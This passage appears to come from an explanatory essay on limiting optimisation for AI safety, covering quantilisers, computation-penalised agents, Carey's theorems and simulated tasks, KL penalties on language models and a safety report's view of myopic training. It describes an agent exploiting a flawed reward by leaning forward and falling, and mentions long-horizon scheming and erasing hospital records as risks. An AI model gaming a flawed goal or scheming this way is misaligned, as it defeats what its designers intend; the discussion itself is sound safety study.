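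In the ticket model, an agent under a computation penalty chooses in exactly this way. It takes the first ticket above its threshold, which is a random pick from all the tickets above it. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it picks from the best 20%, so its expected hidden harm is at most five times the average for the plans it draws from. But the agent's q is √(2c/K), where c is the penalty per draw and K the stakes, so q shrinks as the stakes rise. If the payoffs are 10,000 times as large, the agent accepts only the best 0.2%, and the limit on expected hidden harm rises to 500 times the average. A quantiliser's designer fixes q and also chooses the baseline, whereas a penalised agent draws from whatever plans its training makes easy to produce, which may include the drastic ones.

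Carey proved that the guarantee holds when the stated goal's scores for plans can be too high by any amount but too low only up to a known limit. If the scores can be too low by any amount but too high only up to a limit, either plain imitation of the baseline or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee. If they can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation offers a guarantee.

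Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks by the measure the designer cared about. They did less well against imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. A quantiliser that imitated only the top 1% of human demonstrations clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The tested quantilisers had only samples of human play to learn from and could only approximate a true quantiliser.

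Language model developers use a related restraint when they penalise a model for moving away from its base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the resulting model gets further from the ideal as errors in the reward grow and as this penalty weakens. The corresponding difficulty for a quantiliser is finding a baseline that people can trust. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem, which is hardest for new tasks. For example, if no plan in the baseline would cure a disease, a quantiliser that picks from the best 1% of those plans won't find a cure.

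*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects that limiting the amount of optimisation would add too little safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. It is more favourable to training that rewards planning only a limited time ahead, since this leaves performance on short tasks intact. Such training would discourage long schemes, but not harmful actions that take effect immediately, such as erasing a hospital's records.
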